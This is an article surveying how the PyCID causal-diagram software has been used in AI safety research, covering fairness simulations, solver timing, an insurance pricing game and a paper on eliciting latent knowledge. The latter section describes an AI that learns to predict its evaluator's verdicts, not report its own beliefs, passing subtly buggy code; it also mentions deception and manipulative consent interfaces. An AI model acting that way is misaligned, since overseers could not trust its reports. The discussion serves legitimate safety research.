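*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos, 2012) shows that a solver looking for a Nash equilibrium can ignore any decision that has no reasoning pattern, which sometimes saves an exponential amount of time. In PyCID, a user could find such decisions with `get_reasoning_patterns`, turn each into a chance node with an arbitrary rule and solve the remaining game. This finds one equilibrium of the original game, but there may be others in which the ignored decisions follow different rules.

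If exact probabilities are impractical to compute, a user can estimate a policy's expected utility by simulation. The time for one simulated run grows in proportion to the number of nodes and doesn't depend on treewidth. The number of runs needed depends on how close the policies' expected utilities are. The recommender's best policy gets 0.605 clicks per user, and always showing the heated post gets 0.575. Estimating the 0.03 difference with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 4,800 simulated users for each policy. A difference of 0.003 would take a hundred times as many for the same relative precision.

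Simulation is weakest for rare contexts. A context with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will come up only about ten times in 100,000 runs, too few to choose an action reliably. The user can instead fix the observations that define the context and calculate probabilities for that case alone, if this smaller problem is easy enough to solve exactly.

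## Where the software has been used in AI safety research

AI safety researchers have drawn many causal influence diagrams but used software to analyze few of them. Among five example studies, two used software to compute new results. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, simulated how often predictors become unfair, and Hammond and colleagues compared the speed of PyCID and Gambit. Fox and colleagues used PyCID to check examples that others had solved by hand. Neither Friedl and colleagues nor Vonk and colleagues name a program for their analyses.

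### Simulating unfair predictions

Ashurst and colleagues ask when a predictor treats two groups more differently than the data it learned from. They take the gap between the groups' average predictions, Ŷ, and subtract the gap between their average true outcomes, Y:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}(\hat Y\mid a_1)-\mathbb{E}(\hat Y\mid a_0)\big|-\big|\mathbb{E}(Y\mid a_1)-\mathbb{E}(Y\mid a_0)\big|$$

Here a₀ and a₁ are the two groups. If the result is positive, the predictor has introduced unfairness that was not in the data.

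Their first example is a hiring test. Of the male applicants, 80% have a maths degree and 20% a statistics degree, and for women the shares are reversed. Applicants with a maths degree pass the test 51% of the time and those with a statistics degree 49%, so men pass 50.6% of the time and women 49.4%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. A predictor that is given only the degree and must output "pass" or "fail" makes the fewest mistakes by predicting a pass for every maths graduate and a fail for every statistics graduate. It therefore predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 60 points. A predictor that outputs a probability and is scored by squared error gives 0.51 for maths graduates and 0.49 for statistics graduates, so its average predictions for men and women differ by only 1.2 points.

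The paper also gives a graphical criterion for this kind of unfairness. There are parameters for which every optimal predictor introduces unfairness exactly when a requisite observation is not d-separated from the sensitive attribute. Many diagrams meet this condition, but the criterion doesn't show how common the problem is among the models that fit a diagram, so a simulation is useful.

The hiring diagram is simple enough to work out by hand. If the two degrees' pass rates are random numbers between 0 and 1, half the time one is above 50% and the other below. A pass-or-fail model then predicts a pass for everyone with one degree and a fail for everyone with the other, which widens the gap. The other half of the time, it predicts the same result for everyone and the gap disappears, so half of the random models introduce unfairness. With several correlated inputs, the calculation soon becomes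 unwieldy and simulation makes more sense.

Surprisingly, under squared error, giving the predictor the sensitive attribute always removes the incentive to introduce unfairness. The predictor then predicts the average outcome for people in the same group with the same inputs, so its predictions for each group average out to that group's true average. A predictor without access to gender may rely on an input that carries information about both gender and the outcome, and it cannot separate the two.

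PyCID has a notebook, `Why_fairness_labels`, to go with the paper. Ecosyste.ms lists a report from mid-2022 or earlier that the notebook failed because it called `is_dconnected`, a command that PyCID's diagram class didn't have. The developers have since closed the report.

### Checking examples and timing solvers

Fox and colleagues coded two incentive examples, the extended grade predictor with seven nodes and the recommender with five. These produced no new findings, since tracing the paths by hand gives the same results, but other researchers can add or remove an arrow in the code and immediately see what changes.

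The largest coin game that Hammond and colleagues timed has 18 nodes. They knew the equilibrium in advance and needed a computer only to measure the times, so the thousandfold speed-up is a result about software rather than the safety of an AI system.

When the same paper turns to AI safety, it works by hand. One example is an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows, and the robot has to infer it from what the human does. The diagram covers three time steps. Hammond and colleagues treat the earlier actions as already taken, which leaves the robot's second action as the only decision, and then look for two paths:

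- One leads from the human's preferences, through the human's latest action, to the robot's action. The robot therefore has a response incentive on the human's preferences, which is what the designers of such systems want.
- The other leads from the robot's action, through the next state of the world, to the shared reward. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on that state.

They also calculate how much blame the fetching robot in the warehouse example deserves for a broken item. Their measure takes the increase in the probability of harm compared with an alternative action, and reduces it if the alternative would have had a large disadvantage for the agent. Moving quickly raises the chance of a breakage from 0 to 1/3, and moving slowly would have had no disadvantage for the robot, so the degree of blame is 1/3. There is little need for PyCID here, though it could calculate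 the two probabilities as interventions.

### An insurance market that needed a program

The paper's most detailed application is to UK home insurance. Insurers charged renewing customers more than new ones, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates them, proposed banning the practice. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI pricing systems could worsen this kind of exploitation.

Their game has three agents and eight nodes. Two firms each quote a price, knowing which of them currently insures the customer. The customer then renews, switches or leaves the market. Most of the numbers come from published market data:

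| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost to a firm of providing a policy | £206 |
| Value of a policy to a customer | £296 |
| Cost to a customer of switching | £38 |
| Customers willing to switch | 72% |
| Customers who never switch | 28% |
| First firm's share of customers (assumed) | 60% |

Before the ban, according to the paper, each firm charges its own customers £244 and offers the other firm's customers £206. After the ban, the first firm charges everybody £288 and the second £250. The average customer's benefit, meaning the value of the policy minus all costs, falls from £52 to about £23, so the ban appears to hurt the people it was supposed to protect.

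The paper names no program for this analysis, and the prices after the ban do not appear to be an equilibrium. At £288 and £250, the first firm's willing switchers would save £38 by switching and pay £38 to do it, so they are indifferent. There are two cases:

- **They stay.** The second firm earns 0.4 × £44 = £17.60 per customer in the market. It could charge £295 without losing anyone and earn 0.4 × £89 = £35.60.
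- **They switch.** The first firm keeps only the customers who never switch, and earns 0.6 × 0.28 × £82 = £13.78. By cutting its price to £287, it would keep all its customers and earn 0.6 × £81 = £48.60.

In both cases, one firm gains by changing its price. No other pair of whole-pound prices is an equilibrium either. A firm that is losing its willing switchers always does better by cutting its price just enough to keep them. If nobody is switching, both firms can raise their prices until they reach the maximum of £296, and then the smaller firm gains by dropping to £257 and taking the larger firm's willing switchers. Any equilibrium after the ban must therefore involve random prices.

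The ban might still hurt customers in such an equilibrium, but these figures don't establish that. There are too many possible prices to check reliably by hand, but a short program could have caught the problem. Once the customer's best responses are known, the firms' choices after the ban form a 91-by-91 table of prices, and a program can check every cell for a profitable change in a fraction of a second. Gambit could then search the same table for an equilibrium with random prices.

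### Eliciting latent knowledge

The June 2026 paper by Friedl and colleagues is about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. The paper uses causal influence diagrams for definitions and proofs, and involves no software or experiments.

In the paper, Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most likely. For example, a football referee may rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen are wrong and the referee repeats their call, the referee is honest but not truthful. The paper represents this distinction with two diagrams, one for the real environment and one for what the agent believes about it.

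Developers can reward only the answers that their evaluation process judges to be correct. A system might therefore learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own belief. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator. They illustrate the danger with a system that judges whether computer code is correct, trained on the verdicts of a human engineer:

| Code | Honest answer | Engineer's verdict, and the simulator's answer |
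|---|---|---|
| No bug | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug | Faulty | Faulty |
| Subtle bug | Faulty | Correct |

If the training data contains only the first two kinds of code, an honest system and an evaluation simulator give identical answers and get identical scores. Their answers differ only when a subtle bug turns up later.

The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. A training method that does not distinguish among systems that perform perfectly in training may then produce an evaluation simulator. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues construct an agent that maximises agreement with the evaluator everywhere. This agent also performs perfectly in training, because agreeing with the evaluator there requires the same behaviour as being right.

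The engineer's mistakes during training make the problem worse if the system can learn to predict them. Suppose 1% of the training examples contain subtle bugs that the system can recognise, and the engineer marks all of these examples as correct. An honest system then scores 99%, while a simulator scores 100%. A second theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, every system that performs optimally in this kind of training is an evaluation simulator.

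The main theorem's practical importance depends on its condition that the training method does not favour any perfect performer over another. The theorem doesn't give the likelihood of a simulator, and it doesn't cover methods that favour honest systems for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback. They also assume that the developers and the system represent the world using the same variables, which may not be true of a very advanced system.

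PyCID could solve the code example by computing the best policy once for each mix of code. This would illustrate the theorem but not prove it, because the theorem covers infinitely many environments. A program would have been more useful before the proof, to search small models for a counterexample.

### Two researchers in PyCID's issue tracker

PyCID's issue tracker contains some evidence of use that doesn't appear in published results. The account MaartenCVonk, which evidently belongs to Maarten Vonk, reported the failed equilibrium calculation. Vonk and colleagues mention PyCID as an available tool in their 2025 paper, but they don't say they used it to solve their own example.

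That example is a more detailed version of their deterrence game. A state has strong or weak military capabilities with equal probability and sends an explicit or a vague warning. A potential attacker sees both the capabilities and the warning. The attacker benefits from attacking only if the state is weak, and the warning does not directly affect anyone's payoff. The paper reports eight Nash equilibria.

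This number is easy to confirm by hand for policies that don't randomise. The state has four possible rules for choosing a warning. Under each one, the attacker must attack a weak state and leave a strong one alone. The attacker's policy can vary only in how it would respond if a strong state sent the other warning, which never happens under that rule. There are two possible responses for each of the four rules, which gives eight equilibria.

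The paper then compares observing an explicit warning with forcing one, which can also be done by hand. In the equilibrium where only a strong state warns explicitly, the state's expected payoff after an explicit warning is 1. If its allies force it to warn explicitly regardless of its capabilities, its expected payoff is 0, because the attacker still attacks when the state is weak.

Someone using the other account, sbenthall, reported the broken fairness notebook and asked for a value-of-information test for games. The account appears to belong to Sebastian Benthall. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure for building AI systems for organisations with a legal duty of loyalty and care, such as financial advisers. Designers first establish the system's context and whom it serves. They then assess those people's interests, combine them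 if they conflict, and check that the system is loyal to those people and suitably careful.

A designer can follow this procedure without a solver, although a diagram could help with the loyalty check. Benthall and Shekman warn that a system trained to maximise advertisement clicks can learn to present its interface so that users consent without understanding what they agree to. In a diagram, this would be a path from the choice of interface through consent to clicks, so the system would have an instrumental control incentive on consent.

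### Work that needs other software

Fox lists deception, intention, generalisation and the discovery of agents among the subjects researchers have studied with causal models of this kind. PyCID's solvers are unsuitable for some of this work. In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors defined deception using structural causal games, which PyCID doesn't support. Their experiments involved language models and reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, and used machine-learning code for the computation.

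In 2024, Matt MacDermott and co-authors proposed measuring a system's goal-directedness by how far a goal accounts for its behaviour. As Friedl and colleagues note, their diagrams leave the utility function unknown. PyCID's `solve` command does the reverse, finding the best behaviour for a known utility function.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) is closer to what PyCID can do. It deals with "delicate" parts of the environment, such as a user's opinions, that an agent should not use as a means to its goal. If a delicate variable does not influence the reward, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it. PyCID can test for this, but in a diagram with a few nodes it is obvious that no path leads from the variable to the reward.

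The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project used Analytica to map how disputed assumptions about advanced AI, such as how soon it will arrive and how hard it will be to control, affect the chance of a catastrophe. Analytica suits this because someone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and recalculate everything that depends on it. The results are only as accurate as the probabilities people enter.

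### What the record says about small examples

Fox and colleagues argue that coding small examples can support a researcher's claims, and that random diagrams can provide counterexamples. Neither use requires a large model. A counterexample with five nodes refutes a general claim as conclusively as one with five hundred, and a definition of blame that fails in a two-robot warehouse is wrong even if it works in other cases.

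Fox and colleagues cite seven papers that applied causal influence diagrams to the design of safe and fair AI. At least four appeared before PyCID's first release in March 2021, which suggests that the graphical ideas were useful without the software and that PyCID mainly made them easier to check.

A less favourable reading is that tools limited to small examples have not yet informed a deployed system. None of the five studies describes a developer who changed a product because of a calculation in PyCID, Hugin, GeNIe or pyAgrum. Vonk and colleagues come closest to this criticism, although they write about causal game theory in general, not AI safety. They say that practical applications "remain limited" and that researchers often avoid causal and game-theoretic models because they are hard to understand and implement. They recommend a single tool that would help users collect the numbers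 and build the model.

Both readings fit the evidence because they rest on different standards. Small examples are enough for testing definitions and theorems, which is the purpose of most of these papers. Advising the developer of a real system would require a diagram of that system's training process. Questions about the size of an incentive would also require measured probabilities. Of these examples, only the insurance model uses numbers from a real market, and it is also the one where a program would have helped most.
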